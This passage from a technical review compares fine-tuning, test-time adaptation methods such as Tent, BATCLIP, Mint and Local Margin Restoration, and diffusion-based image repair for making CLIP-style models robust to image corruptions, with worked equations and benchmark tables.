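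FARE takes much less compute than adversarial pre-training, but it is just as uncertain whether it helps with common corruptions. Including ordinary corrupted images in the training data addresses those corruptions more directly.

Latent denoising applies the idea inside a multimodal language model. Training corrupts the image features that enter the language model and teaches the system to recover the clean ones. This corruption is added after the image encoder, so it may not resemble the effect of a dirty lens, a limitation shared by noise in patch embeddings. If the encoder represents a dog in fog as something close to a cat, the language model has only the surrounding context to correct the error. A useful test would corrupt the pixels and compare the system's answers with and without latent denoising.

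### Warning signs

Fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy outside the target task, and testing on that task alone will not reveal the loss. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 CLIP models to recognise 196 types of car. The LAION-2B model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 66.6% to 6.8% on ImageNet, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 41.6% to 2.9%. The LAION-100M model lost much less, falling from 52.5% to 43.9% on ImageNet and from 27.3% to 20.8% on ImageNet-C.

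The user can check for this kind of drift without labels by embedding a few thousand varied, clean photographs before and after fine-tuning and measuring the cosine similarity between each photograph's two embeddings. Low similarity means that the old text embeddings may no longer match the image embeddings, though the encoder may still be useful, because embeddings can rotate without losing information. It is a reason to run a full zero-shot test, ideally with class names unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

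Another warning sign is a gain that appears only on the trained corruptions. If a student trained on Gaussian noise improves by ten points on Gaussian noise and loses two on fog, its average still rises on a benchmark with several kinds of noise. Testing on the held-out corruptions recommended earlier would reveal this. A control fine-tuned without the added corruption would separate robustness from general improvement, which can account for most of a gain, as the counterfactual results show.

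Fine-tuning with labels can make a model's confidence less reliable even when accuracy improves. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, so the model can still lower the loss on training images it already labels correctly by becoming more certain. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. Fitting a small dataset perfectly therefore encourages overconfidence on new images. The temperature chosen for the original model may no longer be suitable after fine-tuning, so users should measure expected calibration error again.

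Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, which covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, can also push down the scores of the other 800. Earlier work cited by Hwang and colleagues found that such a bias explains much of the accuracy lost on absent classes, and that adjusting the scores afterwards can recover a substantial part of it. Some of the fall to 8.5% on ImageNet-C could therefore be reversible. The bias can't explain the fall to 24.5% after tuning on ImageNet-V2, which covers all 1,000 classes.

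## Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts the model during use, whereas fine-tuning ends before deployment. TTA has no labels, so it relies on the model's own predictions and embeddings, which severe corruption makes unreliable.

### One online update

Most recent methods for CLIP change its LayerNorm layers, which rescale the vectors inside each encoder. For a vector $h$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a LayerNorm layer computes

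$$
\text{LN}(h) = w \odot \frac{h - m}{s} + b,
$$

where $w$ holds a scale and $b$ a shift for each entry of the vector, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If one entry responds mainly to fog, lowering its scale weakens the fog signal in every image. The image encoder of a ViT-B/16 CLIP model has about 40,000 of these scales and shifts, less than 0.03% of the model's weights.

An online update on a batch of 64 images goes as follows:

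1. The image encoder turns the images into embeddings.
2. The model compares the embeddings with the class texts and computes probabilities.
3. The program calculates a loss from the embeddings and probabilities, without labels.
4. The optimiser takes one small step that changes the LayerNorm scales and shifts to lower the loss.
5. The model gives its answers, and the next batch starts from the changed weights.

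The program can return the answers from step 2, which saves time, but then the update helps only later batches. Otherwise, it encodes the same images again with the new weights. The methods differ mainly in the loss they use and in when they restore the original weights.

### How entropy minimisation strengthens a wrong answer

Tent's loss is the entropy of the predictions, $H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$, where $q_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Let $o_c$ be the score behind that probability, which for CLIP is the cosine similarity times 100. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the scores would change each one by

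$$
\Delta o_c = -\eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial o_c} = \eta\, q_c\,(H + \ln q_c).
$$

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second class is the correct one. The entropy is 1.03, and a step of size 1 has this effect:

| Class | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong) | 0.500 | +0.168 | 0.561 |
| Second (correct) | 0.300 | −0.052 | 0.270 |
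| Third | 0.200 | −0.116 | 0.169 |

The entropy falls to 0.98, so the loss improves even though the prediction gets worse. Under the formula, the step raises a class's score only if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.357 here. The correct class is below that threshold, so its score falls. In practice, the step changes LayerNorm weights that all images share, so a mistake on one image can also affect the next batch.

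Maharana and colleagues tested Tent on a ViT-B/16 CLIP model at severity 5, with batches of 200 images and a reset after each corruption.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, zero-shot | With Tent | CIFAR-100-C, zero-shot | With Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 37.9% | 15.5% | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| Glass blur | 40.9% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Frost | 77.4% | 82.2% | 49.7% | 36.2% |
| Contrast | 62.4% | 80.6% | 34.6% | 54.5% |
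| Brightness | 84.5% | 91.8% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Average of 15 | 61.2% | 62.0% | 35.8% | 38.0% |

Tent raised average accuracy slightly, but accuracy collapsed under noise. Tent can also lose accuracy when the model starts out fairly accurate. On CIFAR-100-C, it lost 14 points under frost, where the model started at 50%, but gained 20 under low contrast, where the model started at 35%. Tent lowers entropy in both cases, so a user without labels could not have used entropy alone to tell which one had improved.

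Filtering out high-entropy images helps. SAR, a later method for ordinary classifiers, skips images whose entropy exceeds a threshold, which Maharana and colleagues set at $0.4\ln C$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes the threshold is 0.92, so SAR would have skipped the example above. In the same tests, SAR averaged 67.4% on CIFAR-10-C compared with 62.0% for Tent, 41.2% compared with 38.0% on CIFAR-100-C, and 29.7% compared with 25.2% on ImageNet-C.

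### Prompt tuning, WATT and methods without training

The first TTA methods for CLIP did not change the image encoder. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) makes 63 randomly cropped copies of each image and keeps the 10% of views with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the vectors of the text prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction over these views, and restores the original prompt before the next image. TPT gained 2.5 points over zero-shot CLIP on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.4 on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy from 11.2% to 8.5%. Cropping doesn't remove noise, and changing the text embeddings can't separate image embeddings that corruption has pushed together.

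WATT adapts the image encoder separately with several text templates, such as "a photo of a" and "art of the", and averages the resulting weights. In tests by Bao and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C, WATT raised accuracy from 35.8% to 41.9%, but it took about 50 minutes to process 10,000 images, compared with 23 minutes for TPT and 21 seconds for CLIP without adaptation.

Other methods correct only the predictions. TDA stores the embeddings of confidently classified test images and compares new images with them, while ECALP passes labels between similar images. Both are fast, but on ImageNet-C they add less than three points to zero-shot accuracy.

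### BATCLIP and the distance between classes

BATCLIP, the method that Maharana and colleagues propose, updates the LayerNorm layers of both encoders. It sorts each batch by predicted class and averages the image embeddings in each group to get a prototype $\bar v_c$. An average should be less sensitive to a few wrong predictions than the individual images are. With $t_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$ and $\bar H$ for the average entropy, the loss is

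$$
L = \bar H \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \bar v_c \cdot t_c \;-\; \sum_{c \ne l}\left(1 - \cos(\bar v_c, \bar v_l)\right).
$$

The second term pulls each prototype towards its text, and the third pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Maharana and colleagues present the joint adjustment of images and texts as the method's main idea. Their own ablation gives most of the credit to the third term:

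| Loss | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 61.2% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Entropy only | 60.7% | 38.2% | 24.0% |
| Image-text alignment only | 61.2% | 36.6% | 22.8% |
| Separation of prototypes only | 73.2% | 41.4% | 30.1% |
| All three | 73.9% | 42.1% | 30.7% |

These results are again for ViT-B/16 at severity 5, with a reset after each corruption and batches of 200 images for CIFAR and 64 for ImageNet-C. The separation term uses the texts only to assign predicted labels, so it does not train the text encoder. Freezing the text encoder would simplify the method and reduce computation, and would probably lose only about a point.

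The lead over SAR on ImageNet-C is one point. Test-time adaptation (TTA) researchers commonly use a version with only 5,000 images per corruption, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points at 30% accuracy, so the two methods are close.

### Mint and the averages it remembers

Mint increases the between-class variance, computed from predicted labels, to directly counter the variance collapse that Bao and colleagues found. This is difficult with small batches. With 20 images and 1,000 possible classes, most classes that appear have only one image, and its embedding is also the class average, so pushing these averages apart just pushes all the images apart.

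Mint therefore keeps running averages over every image so far: $\tilde z$ for all images and $\tilde z_c$ for those predicted as class $c$. For an image with embedding $z$ and predicted class $c$, it tries to increase

$$
\lVert z - \tilde z\rVert^2 - \lVert z - \tilde z_c\rVert^2,
$$

which moves the image away from the overall average and towards its class. If the averages are fixed, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $2(\tilde z_c - \tilde z)$. In the earlier toy example with a corruption signal of $k = 2$, the average for class 1 is $(0.45, 0, 0.89)$ and the overall average is $(0.22, 0.22, 0.89)$. Their difference is $(0.22, -0.22, 0)$. The shared corruption signal cancels, and what remains is the direction that separates the classes.

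A wrong prediction moves an image towards the wrong class. But Bao and colleagues prove that, in their simplified two-class model, an adaptation step still strengthens the class signal as long as predictions depend more on the class than on the background or random noise.

Mint also averages the gradients of all batches so far, takes one step from the original weights in that average direction, predicts, and then restores the original weights. It is a hybrid of online and episodic TTA because it discards each weight update but keeps the averages. The labels used for adaptation always come from the original encoder, so Mint can't train on its own increasingly wrong predictions. It also gradually mixes the class averages into the text embeddings. An average gets 9% of the weight after 1,000 images and 50% after 10,000.

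Bao and colleagues tested three encoders at severity 5, treating each corruption as a separate stream:

| Encoder and benchmark | Zero-shot | Mint, one image at a time | Mint, batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 59.0% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 35.8% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 39.6% | 45.8% | 47.0% |

Processing 10,000 images took 67 seconds, about three times as long as plain CLIP.

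### "Uniformity First" and the spread of all embeddings

Adachi and colleagues also want to undo the crowding of embeddings, but their method, UnInfo, spreads out all images regardless of class. It therefore doesn't need correct predictions, but it also pushes apart images that should stay close together, such as two photographs of dogs.

UnInfo combines spreading the embeddings with entropy minimisation. It weights the two using an estimate of how much information the predictions carry, so that it mainly spreads the embeddings at first and relies more on entropy minimisation later. This order makes sense for severe noise, because most of the original model's predictions are then wrong.

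The method trains small LoRA matrices in the image encoder instead of the LayerNorm layers. It also keeps a second set of these matrices, the teacher, which is a slow running average of the first set, the student. The student is trained with a penalty for predictions that differ from the teacher's. Because of the averaging, a single misleading batch that quickly changes the student has little effect on the teacher.

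### Local Margin Restoration

When CLIP misclassifies a corrupted image, the correct class is often a close runner-up. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, therefore protect every class whose cosine similarity is within 0.03 of the highest, rather than only the top class. At CLIP's usual scaling, these are the classes with at least a twentieth of the top class's probability. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all three classes would be protected.

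The loss compares the protected set $P$ with the five strongest classes outside it, $N$:

$$
m = \ln\sum_{c \in P}\alpha_c e^{o_c} - \ln\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c \in N}e^{o_c}\right), \qquad L = \ln\left(1 + e^{\gamma - m}\right),
$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the class's share of the probability within $P$, and $\gamma$ is a target for the margin $m$. Lowering the loss raises the protected classes and pushes down the five outsiders. The method ignores images whose top probability is below 30% and gives more weight to confident ones.

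The protection keeps the correct class's lead over the unprotected classes from shrinking, as it can under entropy minimisation, but the correct class still falls further behind a wrong top class. The upward push on each protected class is proportional to $\alpha_c e^{o_c}$, and so to the square of its probability. For an image whose protected classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the second class correct, the wrong top class gets 66% of the push, the correct class 24% and the third class 11%. Any correction of this image has to come from how the shared weights respond to many images together.

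Two other components keep a few classes from taking over. The first lowers the target margin for classes that have already received many updates. If a class has received a share $\rho$ of all the updates, its target is

$$
\gamma = \gamma_0 - \beta\ln(C\rho).
$$

The following table shows how the method treats an image with a margin of 1 under the CIFAR-10-C settings, $\gamma_0 = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$. The last column is the factor $1/(1 + e^{m-\gamma})$ that multiplies the image's gradient.

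| Share of past updates | Target margin | Strength of the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.5 | 97% |
| 10% (an equal share) | 0.3 | 33% |
| 50% | −4.5 | 0.4% |

The second component, bias correction, tracks the average probability of each class over recent batches and lowers the scores of classes that the model predicts too often, without changing the model's weights.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
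|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 61.14% | 35.80% | 24.52% |
| Bias correction only | 67.06% | 40.28% | 28.07% |
| Protected margin only | 58.23% | 35.99% | 33.27% |
| Protected and adaptive margin | 77.38% | 51.07% | 34.35% |
| All components | 77.91% | 53.29% | 36.08% |

On ImageNet-C, most of the gain comes from the protected margin. On the CIFAR datasets, the protected margin helps only when combined with the adaptive margin, which is consistent with the calculation above. Bias correction keeps the encoder frozen and needs only a few additions per batch, yet it outperforms both TDA and ECALP in the same tests.

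The full method improves accuracy over zero-shot CLIP by 16.77, 17.49 and 11.56 points on the three benchmarks. These tests used ViT-B/16 at severity 5, with one update per batch of 64 images and a model reset only at the start of each new corruption. Based on the clean accuracies that Maharana and colleagues measured for this encoder, the method recovers nearly 60% of the accuracy lost to corruption on the CIFAR sets and about 27% on ImageNet-C. Accuracy under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C is still only 23%.

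### Rival results from the developers' own tests

The developers of each method ran these comparisons themselves, including the tests of competing methods. *From Inference to Adaptation* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on the older methods and proposes a new one, ORIGIN. ORIGIN labels all the images in a batch jointly using optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets with the least total mismatch. The matching depends on how similar each image is to each class's text, and on whether similar images go to classes with similar texts. ORIGIN then trains the image encoder's normalisation layers on the resulting labels.

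All the results below are for ViT-B/16, and the zero-shot scores agree almost exactly.

| Method | Tested by | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Huang and colleagues | 61.1% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Zero-shot | Yu and colleagues | 61.1% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Mint | Huang and colleagues | 73.0% | 44.3% | 30.4% |
| Mint | Yu and colleagues | 70.1% | 42.3% | 29.1% |
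| BATCLIP | Huang and colleagues | 73.8% | 42.1% | 30.7% |
| BATCLIP | Yu and colleagues | 73.9% | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| Local Margin Restoration | Huang and colleagues | 77.9% | 53.3% | 36.1% |
| ORIGIN | Yu and colleagues | 81.0% | 50.6% | 33.4% |

BATCLIP's scores hardly change between the two papers, but Mint's differ by up to 2.8 points, so a lead of two or three points may reflect how carefully researchers set up the lower-scoring method. The gains over zero-shot CLIP are much larger. Neither paper tests the other's new method, and each new method comes out ahead in some of the results.

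Another reason for caution is that settings vary between datasets. Huang and colleagues use a different $\beta$ and $\gamma_0$ for CIFAR-10-C than for the other benchmarks, and Maharana and colleagues change the optimiser or learning rate between datasets. A user with an unlabelled stream can't measure which settings work best.

Adaptation that improves accuracy on corrupted images can reduce it on other kinds of images. In tests by Huang and colleagues, BATCLIP lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 46.1% to 40.0%, while their own method raised it to 50.5%.

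### Single images

Huang and colleagues ran three methods on ImageNet-C with one image per update. Local Margin Restoration scored 34.7%, Mint 30.3% and BATCLIP 17.5%, which is seven points below CLIP without adaptation. A batch of one has only one prototype, so BATCLIP loses its separation term, which produces its gains. Smaller batches also mean more updates, so the weights can drift much further if the learning rate stays the same. A stream of 5,000 images gives 79 updates in batches of 64 and 5,000 in batches of one.

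Images processed one at a time still form a stream, however, and Mint and Local Margin Restoration rely on information stored from earlier images to work with small batches. A user who submits a single photograph provides no earlier images. Mint's overall average and class average would both equal that image's embedding, so the push $\tilde z_c - \tilde z$ would be zero and the encoder would not change. TPT is designed for single images, but its gains under corruption are small.

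Huang and colleagues measured 11 milliseconds per image for plain CLIP, 46 for their method, 56 for Mint and 511 for BATCLIP, which also used 18 gigabytes of memory because it updates the text encoder. BATCLIP takes far less time per image in batches of 64, for which Maharana and colleagues report 0.2 seconds per batch.

### Skewed classes

The CIFAR test sets contain equal numbers of every class, and the strongest methods take advantage of this. ORIGIN's matching gives each class the same total weight in every batch. With ten classes, if a batch contained only dogs, the matching would assign 90% of the label weight to the wrong classes. The bias correction in Local Margin Restoration stops changing only when the model predicts all classes equally often on average.

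If a barn camera sees cows 90% of the time and people 10% of the time, and the model recognises both perfectly, each batch would raise the score for "person" relative to "cow" by $0.05 \times \ln 9 = 0.11$ at the published update rate of 0.05. After 20 batches at that rate, the odds of "person" would be nine times too high, and an image that the model originally classified as a cow with 85% probability would be classified as a person.

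The main experiments barely test this risk. Maharana and colleagues varied the mixture of classes only for StatA, a method that adjusts predictions and allows for batches with few classes. On ImageNet-C it scored 23.5% with mildly grouped classes and 24.7% with classes in sequence, compared with 24.5% for zero-shot CLIP. The ordering therefore did not lower StatA's score, but StatA offered little or no gain over zero-shot CLIP on corrupted images. They report no matching scores for BATCLIP, which would probably do badly on such batches. In a batch of dogs, the images it mistook for cats would form a cat prototype, and the loss would push that prototype away from the dogs.

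Anyone who expects an uneven mix of classes should turn off the parts that equalise the classes, or replace the equal shares with the expected ones, and then test on a stream with realistic proportions.

### Changing corruptions and accumulated errors

Maharana, Bao, Huang and their colleagues all report main results with one corruption per stream. If the corruption changed during use, say from sensor noise at night to fog in the morning, the stored averages would still reflect the earlier corruption. Bao and colleagues also tested Mint on a mixture of corruptions and report consistently strong performance. There is some reason to expect this, because the corruption signal still cancels from $\tilde z_c - \tilde z$ if every class has the same mixture. But if most of the foggy images show boats, the boat average contains more fog than the overall average, and the fog does not fully cancel.

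A sudden change in corruption tests a model differently from a random mixture of corruptions, because the model has time to specialise before the change. Mint restores its weights after every batch, so they can't drift, but its running averages weight old and new images equally and so respond slowly late in a long stream. BATCLIP and Local Margin Restoration carry their changed weights into the new conditions.

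Errors can accumulate quickly even when the corruption stays the same. In an ablation on CIFAR-100-C, Yu and colleagues trained the encoder on labels taken directly from CLIP's similarities, and accuracy fell from 35.8% to 18.0%, and under noise from 22.1% to 2.2%. When they used labels from a simple form of optimal transport instead, accuracy rose to 47.4%. Before training, the two sets of labels differed in accuracy by less than three points.

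Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to less noisy labels. The equal class shares probably matter at least as much, because they prevent the model from assigning every image in the stream to one class. Huang and colleagues found the same effect with a different method, the adaptive margin, which added 19 points on CIFAR-10-C. Preventing collapse seems to account for most of the success of adaptation on these benchmarks, which makes the lack of tests with uneven classes more worrying.

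A deployed system needs a way to detect when adaptation is failing. It can run the original model alongside the adapted one and compare how often each predicts every class. If the adapted model starts predicting one class far more often than the original does, the system can restore the original weights with little downside. It is best to avoid repeating the update several times on the same batch, since Maharana and colleagues found that this can fit the LayerNorm weights to that batch's noise.

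### Multimodal language models

Methods for adapting CLIP during use may not transfer directly to multimodal language models, even though these models often contain a CLIP-style image encoder. CLIP classifies an image from a single pooled embedding, while the language model takes as input a sequence of visual tokens, the vectors for separate patches of the image.

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested three such models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, under the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5. They changed no weights. Instead, they shifted and rescaled each internal value $x$ so that its mean and standard deviation matched those for clean images:

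$$
T(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{corrupt}}}\left(x - \mu_{\text{corrupt}}\right).
$$

The program estimated the corrupted statistics online, in batches of 16, and restarted the estimate for each corruption. The last column shows results for a version that corrects some layers more strongly than others.

| Model | Accuracy lost to corruption | Change with correction | Change with weighted correction |
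|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 8.1 points | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| Ovis2-4B | 10.4 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

Piórczyński and colleagues conclude that there is no practically significant gain. Contrast was the main exception, with an average gain of 5.7 points. Results for defocus blur and fog improved by about three points, and results for JPEG compression got slightly worse.

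Their explanation is that corruption changes each token differently. Suppose an image has two tokens, and noise shifts one by $(1, 5)$ and the other by $(1, -5)$. The average shift is $(1, 0)$. Subtracting this average from both tokens repairs the pooled embedding completely but removes only $1/26$ of each token's squared shift. In the three models, most of the shift varied from token to token within an image. The shifts of different images were nearly at right angles to each other, but after averaging over tokens, they pointed in similar directions.

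They confirmed this with a linear probe that classifies images into five scene types from a pooled embedding. Corruption lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and the correction raised it to 84.0%. But the same kind of correction, applied to every token at the same place in the network, recovered none of the language model's lost accuracy.

Piórczyński and colleagues also trained a small network on matching clean and corrupted tokens, which a system in use would not have. The network processed one token at a time and recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy on new images, so a poor estimate of the statistics did not cause the failure. Replacing the corrupted tokens with the clean ones did restore accuracy, which shows that the right correction exists, but finding it requires information from the rest of the image.

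The result covers only corrections that treat every image alike, so it does not rule out test-time adaptation for these models. Tent, BATCLIP and Local Margin Restoration update weights, and nobody has tried those updates on these models. Piórczyński and colleagues doubt that entropy would be a useful signal, because the models' confidence barely predicted whether their answers were right. They see the task as restoring each token, which is closer to repairing the image than to adjusting the model's statistics.

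## Repairing the image before encoding

A repair model changes the image and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. It can process each image separately, so an error on one does not affect the next, whereas in online test-time adaptation an error can affect later images. But the model has to estimate what the scene looked like without the corruption, and a wrong estimate can distort the encoder's output more than the corruption did.

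### Choosing a repair method

A specialised denoiser or deblurrer is the natural first choice for a known corruption, but denoisers tend to do poorly on noise unlike that in their training images. Cheng, Liang and Tan (2024), in *Transfer CLIP for Generalizable Image Denoising*, tried to solve this problem with CLIP itself. They found that several internal feature maps in CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder change little when an image becomes noisy. They froze the encoder and trained a decoder to rebuild the clean image from those features and the noisy image. The decoder was trained on one strength of Gaussian noise but also worked on other kinds of noise. They judged the results by how closely the pixels matched the clean image, so it is unknown whether CLIP would classify the repaired images better.

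Deblurring has a built-in difficulty. Suppose a blur keeps a fraction $K$ of a fine pattern $X$ and the camera then adds noise $n$. Dividing the result by $K$ undoes the blur but magnifies the noise:

$$
\frac{KX + n}{K} = X + \frac{n}{K}.
$$

If blur leaves only 5% of a pattern's contrast, restoring the pattern amplifies the noise twentyfold. A deblurrer therefore has to leave some patterns blurred or fill them in with learned guesses.

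Super-resolution is for small images. Enlarging a picture from 32 pixels across to CLIP's usual 224 increases the pixel count from 1,024 to 50,176. Ordinary resizing interpolates the added pixels, while a super-resolution model predicts plausible detail. *LR0.FM* (2025) includes super-resolution in its tests of zero-shot models.

Diffusion models suit unknown corruptions, because they learn what ordinary photographs look like instead of learning to undo one type of damage.

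### Diffusion repair step by step

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which repairs an image $x_0$ in four steps using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs.

1. **Add noise.** The program mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of variance 1, where $\bar\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains: $x_N = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$.
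2. **Reverse the process.** The diffusion model predicts the noise in the image, removes a little of it, and repeats this for $N$ steps.
3. **Guide the result.** At each step, the program compares coarse versions of the original input and the current estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$. It then shifts the image to make the two more alike.
4. **Classify.** The classifier processes both the input and the repaired image, and the program averages the two sets of probabilities.

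The guidance in step 3 is

$$
x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} - w\,\nabla\lVert \phi_D(x_0) - \phi_D(\hat x_0)\rVert,
$$

where $\phi_D$ shrinks an image by a factor of $D$ and enlarges it again, and $w$ sets the strength of the correction.

This works on noise because the added noise is much larger than the sensor noise already in the image. Suppose $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, so the method scales each pixel value to 71% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.707. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.141. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5 + 0.02} = 0.721$, only 2% more than that of the added noise alone, so the diffusion model removes both.

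Fog is harder to remove than sensor noise because it changes large areas together. Shrinking the image by a factor of four averages each block of 16 pixels, which cuts sensor noise from 0.2 to 0.05. But if fog brightens a whole region by 0.4, that change remains after shrinking. Guidance from the shrunken image therefore steers the diffusion model to keep the fog but not the noise.

Guidance is still essential because without it the repair model loses too much of the original scene. In a test with shot noise and a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy on the repaired images alone was 48.7% with guidance and 19.5% without it. The best guidance strength depends on the corruption. Loosening the guidance by raising $D$ from 4 to 8 increased accuracy under elastic distortion from 32.3% to 41.6% but lowered it under shot noise from 48.7% to 40.4%.

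### Why a better-looking image can be harder to classify

Researchers often score repairs by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixels. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$
\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.
$$

In a blurred patch of black and white stripes, each pixel may be equally likely to have been 0 or 1. Filling the patch with grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25. Drawing one of the two possible stripe patterns at random gives an error of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. Grey has the lower error, but it removes the stripes that might identify a zebra.

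A diffusion model tends to draw the stripes, which looks sharper but risks inventing detail. Gao and colleagues show an example in which diffusion added false details to a clean photograph of a peacock. Invented detail can also come from the corruption. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frosty photograph of a salamander. A ResNet-50 classified it as a garden spider, with the salamander among its top five predictions. After DDA strengthened the frost pattern, the top prediction became "spider web" and the salamander dropped out of the top 25.

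Even a convincing repair can contain traces that were absent from the classifier's training data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, SDA, whose developers found that diffusion-restored images still did not match the classifier's expected input. SDA fine-tunes the classifier on images that have passed through a diffusion model, so it loses the convenience of leaving the classifier unchanged.

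DDA's own results show how much repair can lower accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for five ImageNet classifiers. Swin models are transformers, ConvNeXt models are convolutional, and T and B mean tiny and base.

| Classifier | No repair | Repaired image only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
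| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

The two strongest classifiers were less accurate on the repaired image alone than on the damaged one. Averaging the predictions for both images made repair useful for all five classifiers, but it can't correct a confident mistake on the repaired image. Suppose the classifier gives the right class 60% on the damaged image and 5% on a bad repair, for an average of 32.5%. If a wrong class gets 10% and 70%, its average is 40%, and the classifier chooses it instead.

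Whether restoration helps also depends on how the classifier was trained. *Learning degraded image classification with restoration data fidelity* (2021) reports that restoration helped a classifier trained on clean images but hurt one trained on degraded images. A CLIP encoder already fine-tuned on noisy images may therefore do better without a denoiser.

### Repaired images compared with adapted models

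Gao and colleagues compared DDA with Tent, the entropy-minimising method described earlier, under several conditions, all at severity 5. "Mixed" means a single stream contains all 15 corruptions in random order.

| Method and conditions | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| DDA, under any of these conditions | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Tent, one corruption, shuffled classes, batches of 64 | 37.8% | 50.6% | 54.3% |
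| Tent, one corruption, shuffled classes, single images | 11.4% | 25.6% | 35.6% |
| Tent, one corruption, classes in order, batches of 64 | 10.4% | 7.6% | 30.5% |
| Tent, mixed corruptions, shuffled classes, batches of 64 | 6.5% | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| Tent, mixed corruptions, classes in order, batches of 64 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

With large, shuffled batches and one corruption at a time, Tent beats DDA by eight to eleven points. DDA's advantage is that it handles each image separately, so the order or mixture of images cannot change its score. When corruptions are mixed and classes are shuffled, DDA beats Tent with ResNet-50 and Swin-T but loses with ConvNeXt-T.

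The mixed-setting scores in the table come from the run in which Tent classified each batch as it arrived. The paper's main comparison lists higher Tent scores for Swin-T (44.1%) and ConvNeXt-T (51.9%), which match a run where Tent first adapted to the entire test set. DDA would outperform Tent only with ResNet-50 by those figures.

The comparison also uses an unusually aggressive version of Tent that updates every layer except the final classification layer. Changing so many weights makes collapse more likely, so the failures don't show how the newer CLIP methods that update only LayerNorm weights would perform.

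### Noise accounts for most of the gain

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to extend diffusion repair beyond noise with Generalized Diffusion Adaptation (GDA), which replaces DDA's guidance with three goals. Predictions should be confident and consistent across 16 altered copies of the repaired image, the repaired image should be similar, as measured by CLIP, to a text such as "photo-realistic", and its small regions should match those of the input.

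GDA was compared with DDA and DiffPure using ResNet-50 at corruption severity 3. DiffPure, an older method designed to remove adversarial changes, adds and removes noise without guidance.

| Corruption family | No repair | DiffPure | DDA | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.6% | 17.0% | 33.4% | 37.0% |
| Blur | 30.5% | 9.3% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Weather | 45.1% | 11.4% | 39.7% | 46.5% |
| Digital | 50.1% | 25.6% | 47.9% | 52.0% |
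| Published average | 37.3% | 15.83% | 36.9% | 41.7% |

DDA gained ten points on noise but lost two to five on each of the other families, so it was no better overall than leaving the images unrepaired. At severity 5, it had gained 11 points on average with the same classifier. Milder corruption leaves less to repair, so the side effects matter more. Tsai and colleagues also ran DDA with ten reverse steps in this test instead of the usual 50.

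These figures are inconsistent, so they need some caution. Another table in the paper gives DDA 38.9%, slightly above the score without repair. GDA's four family scores average 42.9%, not 41.7%. A second set averages 41.7% but shows a gain of only two points on blur instead of nearly six. In both sets, the gain is largest on noise. Tent still did better overall in the same study, at 43.9%, even though it was reset after every batch of 16 images.

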